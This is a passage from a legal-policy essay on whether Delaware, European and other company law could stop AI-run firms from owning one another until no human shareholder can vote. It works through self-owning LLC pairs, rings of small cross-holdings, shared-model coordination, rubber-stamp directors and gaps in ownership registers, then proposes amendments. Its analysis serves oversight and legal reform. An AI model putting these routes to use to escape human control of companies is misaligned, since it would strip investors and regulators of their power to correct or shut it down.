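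Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working rules. New York's own rules let an LLC exist without members for 180 days by default, or for another period set in the operating agreement. Virginia allows an LLC to start with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The drafters of the uniform act that many states have copied deliberately allowed "shelf" LLCs, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. Even an LLC that must dissolve continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

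These examples show that an LLC can lack members for a while, but they are weaker evidence that it can lack them forever. Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company differs from one run by software. Delaware's wording also supports Scherer more than New York's does. Delaware's statute defines an LLC as "having 1 or more members", and section 18-801 dissolves an LLC that has none unless a new member joins within 90 days or another period set by the agreement. A founder could set that period at 500 years, but the LLC avoids dissolution only if someone joins within it, so its status in the meantime would be doubtful.

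German lawyers have debated a similar question since 1915, when Max Hachenburg argued that a private limited company, or GmbH, could survive indefinitely without members if it bought all its own shares or inherited them from its only member. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that the prevailing German view allows such a company only for a transitional period before it dissolves. They point out that one objection, that a company without members has nobody to make decisions, is much weaker if software can make them.

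Scherer's argument from definitions does not work against two LLCs that own each other, because each has a member. The remaining argument, that the result is absurd, has some precedent in company law, since Allen looked past the literal majority test in *Speiser*. But he was interpreting the vague words "belonging to" and had more than a century of decisions to guide him. Delaware's LLC Act has no such phrase, and its stated policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

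Allen was also protecting public shareholders whose votes the structure had made worthless. Bayern's founder is the only investor and leaves voluntarily, so it is hard to say who has been wronged. Bayern imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out about the robot and sue. They would need a legal claim, and the court would have to decide who gets the house if the LLC can't keep it. He expects judges to meet the question in cases like this, after the LLC has done business with many people, and to be reluctant to undo all those transactions.

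He adds that the technique needs to work in only one state, because American courts generally decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that the technique works and considers it dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. He expects such companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A court can't imprison software or deter it through fear, and the software can copy itself or sacrifice one of its companies.

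LoPucki sees the company mainly as a disguise for the software. The software can trade under the company's name, and most American states do not find out who controls the companies they register. If a state or country tightens its rules, the company can move to another. Because states compete for registration fees, LoPucki doubts that any government could regulate software-run companies effectively.

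This danger can arise without an ownership loop. Bayern himself notes that an organiser could name a false member, and that operating agreements are private and normally never seen by the state. A rule against cross-ownership would do little about either problem. LoPucki's argument therefore supports checks on who is behind a company more than it supports a new voting bar.

### Legislation and cases since then

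Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, requiring most small companies to report who owns or controls them. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rules no longer applied to a pair of Delaware LLCs.

State legislatures have made it easier for software to run a company. Many of the new laws concern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool money and make decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared digital record. Members usually vote with digital tokens. Bayern notes that a 2018 Vermont law lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

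Wyoming went further in 2021 and recognised LLCs that are "algorithmically managed". It requires that someone be able to update the underlying programs, and it dissolves an organisation that takes no action for a year. A program that acts regularly would easily avoid dissolution. The update requirement rules out a company whose program nobody can change, but the person or system making the changes doesn't have to answer to human members. Wyoming added a nonprofit form in 2024 for groups with at least 100 members. Utah and Tennessee also have DAO laws.

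The court cases have mostly involved groups that did not register as companies. In 2023, a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, after treating it as an unincorporated association that regulators could sue. In 2024, another federal judge in the state allowed a claim to proceed that large investors in Lido DAO were general partners, which would make them personally liable for its debts. The judges in both cases could look for the people behind the software because no registered company shielded those people from claims. The decisions are therefore little guide to how courts would treat Bayern's LLCs, which have limited liability and no human members.

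Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. These laws probably wouldn't block Bayern's technique, because the legal person is the LLC and the software only determines the LLC's actions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would come closer to blocking it by barring AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers, but an agreement could still name no manager and bind the LLC to follow the software's output.

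### When a company holds its own shares for someone else

Trusts raise an older version of the problem. Under an exception at the end of Section 160(c), nothing in the section limits a corporation's right to vote "its own stock, held by it in a fiduciary capacity". Banks are the main users of this exception, since the trusts they manage for customers may hold the bank's own shares.

The exception for a bank's own shares held in customers' trusts makes sense if the bar is meant to stop directors from buying votes with the company's money. The customers' money paid for these shares, and a bar would take away votes that exist for the customers' benefit. But the bank's directors control how the bank votes. If a bank has 100 shares and holds 30 of them in customers' trusts, its board can start an election with 30 votes, just as it could if a subsidiary held those shares and were allowed to vote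 them. A trustee must vote in the beneficiaries' interest, but that duty is hard to enforce in a board election because the directors may sincerely believe that the customers are better off with the current board.

In *Cleveland Trust v. Eaton* (1970), the Ohio Supreme Court considered whether a bank could vote its own shares that it held in trust. Statutes elsewhere treat such shares quite differently.

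California's Corporations Code takes nearly the opposite approach to Delaware's. Under section 703(c), a company's shares generally have no vote when the company or its subsidiary holds them as a fiduciary. However, the company may vote the shares if the person who created the trust, or the beneficial owner, has and uses a right to give binding instructions. A co-trustee whom the bar does not affect may also vote them alone. Federal law has a similar rule for national banks in elections of their directors.

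| | Who decides how the 30 trust shares vote |
|---|---|
| Delaware | The bank's board, subject to its duties as trustee |
| California, if the customers give binding instructions | The customers |
| California, if there is an unaffected co-trustee | The co-trustee |
| California, otherwise | Nobody |

California's rule lets people outside the board use the votes while preventing the board from doing so. This seems the better compromise, although many customers will never send instructions, so their votes will be lost.

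Delaware's exception applies to any corporation, not only banks, and to holdings of any size. If an owner put all of a corporation's shares into a trust for its employees and named the corporation as trustee, the exception, read literally, would let the corporation's directors vote every share and re-elect themselves. The employees could sue if the directors abused the position, and a court might remove the corporation as trustee because of the conflict of interest. But section 160(c) would not stop the vote, although it would if the corporation held the shares for itself.

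Delaware also permits trusts that serve a purpose instead of particular people. Such a trust has no beneficiaries to bring a claim, so someone else must be responsible for enforcing it. In 2022, the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia moved all its voting shares into a purpose trust meant to protect the company's values. No human being has owned a voting share in Patagonia since then, and this did not require an ownership loop. However, people still run the trust and can replace the board.

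### The employees' trust in Hogg v Cramphorn

A board that can't vote shares itself can place them with trustees who are likely to support it. The directors of Cramphorn, an English company, did this when a Mr Baxter offered to take over the company. They set up a trust for the employees, with the chairman as one of the trustees, and issued the trustees 5,707 preference shares with ten votes each. The trustees paid for the shares with an interest-free loan from the company.

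The trust was not a subsidiary, so a ban on subsidiaries holding their parent's shares did not cover it. Hogg, a shareholder, challenged the scheme on another ground in *Hogg v Cramphorn*, reported in 1967. Mr Justice Buckley accepted that the directors honestly believed they were protecting the company and its staff, but held that they had used their power to issue shares for an improper purpose, to keep control away from Baxter.

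The judge adjourned the case instead of cancelling the shares at once, because the other shareholders could approve what the directors had done. He let them vote on it, without counting the votes on the new shares. This resembles a voting bar that lasts for one meeting. Unlike a permanent bar, it lets outside shareholders decide whether they want the trust.

British directors still have a duty to use their powers only for proper purposes, now in section 171 of the Companies Act 2006. The duty applies whatever legal form the friendly holder takes, so directors can't escape it by choosing a trust over a company. Like Delaware's duty of loyalty, it is hard to enforce in a fully closed loop, because there are no outside shareholders. Hogg was an outside shareholder with a reason to sue, and the judge could leave the decision to other shareholders like him.

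### Which routes need a human

All of these structures need a person to set them up, but they differ in what they need from people later.

| Route | Who sets it up | Whose help it needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLCs that own each other | A founder | A contact person with no say in the business |
| An LLC with no members | A founder | The same, and perhaps a new member before a deadline |
| A corporation that votes its own shares as trustee | An owner who puts shares in trust | Its directors, who decide the votes |
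| An employees' trust | The directors | Trustees willing to support the board |

The trust routes depend on continuing human choices. Directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons, so even if they follow an AI system's advice, they can stop following it. Trustees can also change their minds about the board. A trustee can be a company, which puts the human decision one step further away.

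Bayern's pair needs no such decisions, unlike an LLC whose founder stays on as the only member. Bayern calls the latter arrangement fragile because the founder could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits.

He contrasts it with a sturdier arrangement, which keeps human members but makes them powerless. An organiser pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. The organiser then pays 20 of them another small sum to promise to vote no every time. Eleven refusals would block a proposal, so the plan works even if nine of the 20 break their promise. The LLC would satisfy a rule that only required a company to have human members, because it formally has a thousand human owners with votes.

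Delaware does require the pair to have one human being, in a clerical role. Under section 18-104 of the Delaware Code, each LLC must give its registered agent, which receives legal papers for it, the name and contact details of a natural person authorised to receive the agent's messages. This person can be an employee or a designated agent, and needs no power over the business. If the LLC has no current contact, the registered agent may resign. The LLC then has 30 days from the filing of the resignation to find a new agent. If it fails, the state cancels its registration, which would also leave the other LLC without its only member. Software that can hire a lawyer could presumably hire a new contact within those 30 days.

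## Would these rules stop AI-run firms from closing a loop?

Two LLCs can own each other and then need little more than a contact person. But most large businesses are corporations, with shares, elections and investors, and it is less clear that AI-run corporations could escape their human shareholders' control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to competitors that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers, so investors would have a commercial reason to hand those decisions over. If wages then shrank as a share of the economy, people might still benefit through the capital they own. But the paper adds that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". An ownership loop is one legal form this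 could take.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The legal question depends less on that assumption, because even simple software could run a firm inside a loop.

The claim to test is that existing law already prevents AI-run firms from owning one another until no human shareholder has a say. For voting bars to achieve this, four things must be true:

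1. The loop works through votes.
2. The holders are of a kind and size that the rules name.
3. Someone notices, has standing (the right to bring a case) and wants to sue.
4. The votes that the law takes away pass to people outside the loop.

A ban on holding the shares can work without the fourth, because it forces the companies to sell them, but someone still has to enforce it.

### Does the loop work through votes?

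In the decided cases, control depended on whether the disputed shares could vote. Speiser needed the votes from Health Med's 42% stake to keep control of Health-Chem, and Korea Zinc's board needed Young Poong's 25% stake not to count. Software can run a corporation only if its board allows it. If outside shareholders hold all the votes that count, they can elect directors who switch the software off.

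A board can stay in office for a long time without a shareholder vote. Delaware directors serve until shareholders elect successors, and under the default rule in section 223 of the state's corporation law, the remaining directors can fill vacancies themselves. A board of three could replace its members one at a time for a century. It would need shareholders' approval for a merger or a change to the charter, but a company can operate without doing either.

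This works only if nobody outside the loop can force an election. Any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order a meeting once 13 months have passed since the last one, or sooner if the company missed a date it had set. The firms in the loop then need votes to keep control. So the premise holds only while there are outside shareholders.

A voting bar protects outside shareholders' power to choose, but they may choose to keep the software. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, a board that promises to bring back human managers could lose an election even when people hold every vote.

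### Are the holders ones that the rules name?

The voting bars apply no matter who makes a company's decisions, so legislators don't need to mention AI for the bars to cover AI-run firms.

The rules cover particular holders, and a planner can choose others. Iwai's ring of small holdings stays below every threshold, and an LLC's membership interests are not shares. People could always have built such structures, but they would have had to pay lawyers, manage thousands of shareholdings and trust dozens of other boards.

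AI makes all of this easier. LoPucki cites Bayern's observation that software that controls one legal entity can form others and put other software in charge of them. New companies are shells until they have money, so forming them would not by itself give control of an established business. But a ring of shells could buy shares in one with borrowed money or with profits from its first members.

Two defecting boards can be enough to break Iwai's ring of twelve, so the companies need to trust each other. This is also less of a problem if the same model runs all twelve with similar instructions, because their decisions are likely to be similar and one or two are less likely to break away.

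The similarity also creates a weakness, because whoever can retrain the model, change its instructions or switch it off can change the votes of all twelve companies at once. A supplier that rents the model to the companies may have more power over the ring than any shareholder does, but no supplier has that power if each company runs its own copy of a model that anyone can download.

### One model behind many companies

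Another difficulty is whether being run by the same AI could itself bring companies within the rules. Suppose eleven companies each own 5% of company A, and one AI model runs all twelve. A owns no shares in the others, and no contract links any of them. Together, the eleven hold 55% of A's votes, enough to decide its elections.

There is no ownership loop here, because A has no stake in its own shareholders. The eleven have shareholders of their own, who can replace the boards that use the model. People lose all say only if the chain of ownership also forms a loop, so the harder case is Iwai's ring under common AI management.

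#### Control

A court might accept that the model, or the firm that operates it, controls all the companies, but that would be of limited help. Section 160(c) takes away votes if the company that issued the shares controls the holder, and here the model or its operator would control both.

This situation can already arise with a human owner. If one person owns 60% of A and 60% of B, and B owns 10% of A, Delaware law lets B vote that 10% because A does not control B. If an AI model controlled both companies instead, A would still not control B. The British ban on holding a parent's shares and the Japanese and Korean thresholds also depend on the issuer's control of, or stake in, the holder.

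#### Dominant influence

German law comes closest to having a suitable category. Under section 18(2) of the Stock Corporation Act, companies under unified management form a group even if none depends on another. But section 71d covers only the issuer's own subsidiaries, so belonging to the same group is not enough for it to apply. German courts also generally require a dominant influence to have a basis in company law, and a contract to supply software does not provide one.

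Under Italian law, one company can control another through a contract that gives it dominant influence. An AI supplier might therefore count as controlling a firm that could not operate without its model. The supplier would then be the parent, so the bar would cover the firm's shares in the supplier, but not its shares in the supplier's other customers.

#### Acting in concert

Rules on acting in concert fit common management better because they do not require one company to control another, but they do require some form of cooperation. If copies of a model exchange messages and agree to support each other's boards, a regulator could treat this as an agreement between the companies. Such an agreement might be easier to prove than one human directors reach in an unrecorded conversation, because software often leaves a record.

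It is much harder to show that the companies form a group if the copies never communicate. Each copy may receive the same question about re-electing a board and give the same answer. Investors who independently follow the same voting adviser do not normally become a group for that reason alone, and the companies' lawyers would make that comparison. A regulator would have a stronger case if somebody had instructed all twelve copies to back existing boards within the ring.

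Even then, the main American remedy would be disclosure, which leaves the votes in place.

#### Belonging to

Delaware judges applying the words "belonging to" would consider who paid for the shares. If A financed the other companies' purchases, common management would strengthen the argument that the shares belonged to A. If each company used its own money, management by the same model would add little to that argument, because section 160(c) does not bar votes merely because they are predictable.

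None of these four terms was designed for shared decision-making without shared ownership, so a court would have to stretch each of them to cover it. The duty of loyalty remains available when directors arrange the holdings to protect themselves, but is much less useful if they honestly follow the model's advice and can show a business reason for each purchase.

### Who would notice, and who could sue?

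The third premise is fairly likely to hold at an ordinary listed company, because large holdings are hard to hide. Investors disclose them, rivals study the shareholder register, and anyone who loses an election has a reason to check which votes counted.

A loop between private companies may never be challenged in court. Speiser's loop reached court only because he and his partner fell out, and two copies of one model would have no board seats to fight over. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and at too large a scale for people to supervise closely. A loop could form through many small transactions that each look routine.

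#### What ownership registers record

A beneficial-ownership register is meant to identify the people behind a company. The American register would have listed anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it, including senior officers. Companies in a loop with no human owners would therefore still have had to report a human manager. But in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed nearly all the relevant companies from the register.

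EU countries have registers of companies' beneficial owners, which generally list anyone who owns more than 25% of a company. If nobody owns or controls enough of a company, it reports its senior managers instead. That gives the police someone to contact, but it makes a closed loop look much like a company with fifty unrelated investors who each own 2%.

Loops also complicate the arithmetic. Suppose a woman owns 20 of A's 100 shares, B owns 60, and A owns 60 of B's 100 shares. Her direct stake is below 25%. She also has an interest in the A shares held by B, because A owns most of B. If *x* is her full share of A:

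*x* = 0.20 + (0.60 × 0.60 × *x*)

This gives *x* = 0.3125, or about 31%, so whether she passes the threshold depends on whether anyone follows the chain back to A.

Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, requires companies to multiply the stakes along each chain and add the results. It also lowers the threshold to exactly 25%. A company that can identify no beneficial owner will have to state this, justify it and name its senior managers. Investigators could use those statements to list companies to check for loops, although the list would also include many ordinary companies with scattered owners.

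In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened the registers to everyone, and journalists and campaigners now generally have to show a legitimate interest to get access.

#### Creditors and sellers

People outside the loop may still have claims against its members. Bayern notes that software must at least be able to hire a lawyer when somebody sues, or it will lose by default. A creditor who wins a judgment against a Delaware shareholder can have that shareholder's shares sold to pay the debt, and the sale could open a loop that no shareholder was able to challenge.

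Suppose A and B own all the shares in each other and A fails to pay a large debt. A court orders the sale of 51 of A's 100 shares in B to an unrelated buyer. B still owns all of A, so A is B's subsidiary and cannot vote the 49 shares it has left. The buyer therefore has the only votes in B and controls A through B's board.

The same debt has much less effect on a pair of LLCs. Under Delaware law, the creditor of an LLC's member can normally obtain only a charging order, which gives it the payments that the member would have received. The creditor does not become a member or gain any say in the business. In both cases, creditors have no such remedy against a profitable loop that pays its bills.

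British law creates another possible claimant, because a transfer of a parent's shares to its subsidiary is void and the seller remains the legal owner. If the shares later become valuable, the seller, unlike the companies inside the loop, has a financial reason to come forward. A German rule instead requires the companies to sell the shares, which gives former shareholders no comparable incentive.

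### Who gets the votes?

A voting bar would have given public shareholders a clear majority at Health-Chem. The result would be the same even if every company in the group used AI, as long as enough of the remaining shareholders were people or represented people.

In a fully closed loop, there are no outside shareholders to gain voting power when a firm is barred from voting its shares. Even if a loop has outside shareholders, the bar may not give people control, because those shareholders may be AI-run firms. Suppose B holds 60 of A's 100 shares and cannot vote them. Another AI-run firm, X, owns 25 of the other 40, and people own 15. The bar raises X's share of A's votes from 25% to 62.5%, which is enough to elect the whole board.

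One answer is that X must have owners too. Investigators who follow each chain of ownership upward will eventually reach a person, a government or an entity without owners, such as a foundation, unless the chain returns to a company they have already seen. If people own X's shares, they can replace its board and, through it, A's. But if a second closed loop owns X, the votes have only moved from the first loop to the second.

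### The four premises in practice

The four cases below show which premises hold under Delaware law. In the first, a subsidiary owns 30% of a listed parent. In the second, two corporations own all of each other. In the third, fifty corporations each own 1% of each of the others. The fourth is Bayern's pair of LLCs.

| Case | Loop needs votes | Rule names the holder | Someone can and would sue | Votes pass to people |
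|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed parent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed pair of corporations | No | Yes | No shareholder would | No |
| Ring of fifty | Yes | No | Yes, but without a clear rule to use | They would if a rule applied |
| Pair of LLCs | No | No | No member would | No |

Only the listed parent satisfies all four. Whether or not AI manages the parent, its subsidiary cannot vote the parent's shares, investors can check the holding, and the holders of the other 70% decide the election.

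Delaware's bar comes too late for the closed pair. The time to stop the loop is before the last outsider sells, while she can still object to the price or challenge the directors' motives. Some European holding bans would prevent most such pairs from forming, though Britain's exception for shares acquired before a company became a subsidiary could still allow some.

The rules fail to stop the ring of fifty for a different reason, which is that no single holding is large enough to trigger them. The other 49 companies together hold 49% of each member, and people outside the ring hold 51%. If the ring votes together, more than 96% of the outside shares have to vote against a board to defeat it. The outside shareholders would choose every board if the law barred the companies from voting their shares in each other. They could sue over the directors' reasons for creating the ring, but those reasons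 would be hard to prove.

The pair of LLCs fails all four tests, and a new bar on voting cross-held interests would change little.

### Directors have to be people

Other parts of the law put people in charge of companies whatever happens to the votes. The most important is section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law, which requires every director to be a natural person. British companies need at least one human director, and in Germany every member of a stock corporation's management board must be human.

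This makes a closed pair of corporations less independent than Bayern's LLCs. Even if no shareholder can vote, the directors still have the legal power to run the business. They could dismiss the software, or issue new shares to outsiders and so end the loop. A few people whom nobody can vote out therefore control the loop, and the software depends on their cooperation.

That may not be much of a safeguard. A Delaware board can have a single member, and one person can sit on the boards of all fifty companies in a ring. A founder could hire directors to sign whatever the software produces. A director who never exercised any judgment would probably breach her duties, but the shareholders who could sue her are companies inside the loop.

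Contracts can also restrict directors. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the same law has let a corporation promise a shareholder that it will not take specified actions without someone's consent. If the shareholder is an LLC that follows software's instructions, the contract could give that LLC a veto over removing the software or issuing shares. The directors would still owe fiduciary duties when they signed and performed the contract, but it would again be unclear who would sue to enforce those duties.

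A director's death is harder to provide for by contract. If a company's only director dies and nobody can vote its shares, an officer could call a meeting, but no one could elect a successor. A careful founder would therefore appoint several directors so that the survivors can fill each vacancy.

### Custodians and dissolution

Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian to run a corporation if its shareholders are too divided to elect directors, if deadlock on the board threatens the business, or if the company has abandoned its business. A loop run by one model meets none of these conditions. Its directors agree, its business continues, and its shareholders fail to elect anyone because they have no votes, not because they are divided. Only a shareholder can apply for a custodian, although a creditor can ask for a receiver if the company is insolvent.

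The attorney general can ask the court under section 284 to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse or misuse of its powers, and does not need to be a shareholder to do so. Bayern accepts that the state might seek to dissolve an entity run by software. But if the companies have paid their taxes and harmed nobody, the court would have to decide that owning each other is an abuse in itself.

When a company is dissolved, whatever remains after it pays its debts goes to its shareholders. If the state dissolved only A, B would receive A's remaining property, including all of B's own shares, and would become its own sole shareholder. To prevent this, the state would have to act against both companies together and provide for someone to receive the final surplus.

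### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Legislatures in at least nine American states have considered or passed laws against AI personhood or consciousness, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). North Dakota enacted one in 2023, after Idaho and before Utah. Tennessee followed on April 28, 2026, with a law that excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

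The Tennessee bill's sponsors had company management in mind. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026) mentions the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives. But the bill's original text, *Senate Bill 837* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2025), keeps corporations, firms and associations within the definition of a person. Such a law would prevent software from owning shares but still allow a company that follows software's instructions to own them.

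The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further, barring AI systems from owning property as well as from holding company office. The bill would attribute assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

The bill's definitions matter more for a loop than its bans. A "person" can be any entity the state recognises, and the "owner" of an AI system can be a corporation. Company A could therefore operate the software that runs it, and the law would attribute A's assets to A. The bill also requires owners to oversee AI systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. If A owns the software and follows it in every decision, the software would in effect oversee itself.

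The part on liability might be more useful. It would let a claimant try to recover money from a parent company if somebody had deliberately given an AI-related subsidiary too little money to pay for the harm it caused. In a closed pair, each company's parent is the other, so an injured person could pursue the assets of both. This would compensate victims but would not restore anybody's vote.

This design fits the sponsor's purpose. Representative Claggett told News From The States that courts should hold responsible the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". He has in mind a person who uses AI as an excuse, but there may be no such person left in a loop that runs for decades.

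The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists it as still in the Technology and Innovation Committee. *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) reported that eight AI bills were waiting there and that Ohio was unlikely to pass major AI rules this year. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the legislature's two-year session.

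Legislators elsewhere have considered similar proposals. A Missouri bill, as summarised by the state's House of Representatives, would also bar AI systems from holding office in a company. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April 21.

Loops could still form even if every state passed Ohio's bill, because the bill regulates what an AI system may be or own, while a loop depends on what companies may own.

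### Amendments and their costs

Lawmakers could close most of the gaps without mentioning AI. The simplest change would be to require every corporation to have a chain of voting shares leading to a holder outside its loop. Companies without such a chain would have a year to sell shares to outsiders.

This would place little burden on ordinary corporate groups. A wholly owned subsidiary would comply through its parent, whose shares belong to investors. The Hyundai ring would comply too, since outsiders own shares in each member. A cruder rule that every company must have a human shareholder of its own would outlaw wholly owned subsidiaries, which nearly every large group uses. Foundations and purpose trusts would need an exemption, and lawmakers would have to decide who should supervise them.

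A founder could try to satisfy the requirement by giving one share to a friend who promises to vote as the software decides. Germany already voids contracts to vote on a company's instructions, and other countries could copy that rule, but the friend could still choose to follow the software. If the law also barred all votes on shares held within the loop, however, her one share would give her control of every company in it, and the founder would rely entirely on her loyalty.

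The remaining gaps need separate changes.

| Gap | Possible amendment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shareholder can sue | Let creditors, employees and the attorney general seek a custodian if nobody outside the loop can vote | Some nuisance claims |
| Small holdings add up | Bar a ring's members from voting in board elections if together they hold more than 20% | Banks, insurers and funds may lose votes |
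| LLCs need no votes | Require someone outside the loop who can amend the agreement | Less freedom for joint ventures and financing vehicles |
| Registers do not show loops | Make companies report any chain that leads back to them | More paperwork for large groups |
| One system decides many companies' votes | Treat those companies as a single holder | Unrelated users of the same model may lose votes |

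The custodian would need the power to sell shares to outsiders, because a custodian who only ran the business would leave the loop intact. The court could dismiss most nuisance claims quickly by asking the company to name one eligible voter outside the loop.

The rule on rings would be less burdensome if it applied only to board elections. Banks and insurers connected through small holdings could still protect their own investments by voting on mergers and charter changes. German law makes a similar distinction for reciprocal holdings in listed companies.

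The choice is harder for LLCs because lenders often use financing vehicles that have no owner in the usual sense, to protect the assets if the business behind them fails. A charity may hold the shares, and the documents may leave almost no discretion to anyone. Giving an outsider full power to amend the agreement would undermine the arrangement that lenders paid for. A power that applied only after the debts were repaid or if the business changed would protect most of these vehicles and still cover an LLC that trades indefinitely.

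Common AI management would be the hardest to regulate fairly. Only a few suppliers offer the most capable models, so thousands of unrelated companies may use the same one. A rule based on the model alone could therefore take votes away from a large part of the market. A better test would apply only if the same operator or instructions determine how several companies vote and those companies also hold shares in one another. It would not cover companies whose copies of a model independently reach the same decision. If companies disclosed which AI system casts their votes, other shareholders could at least see which companies use the same one.
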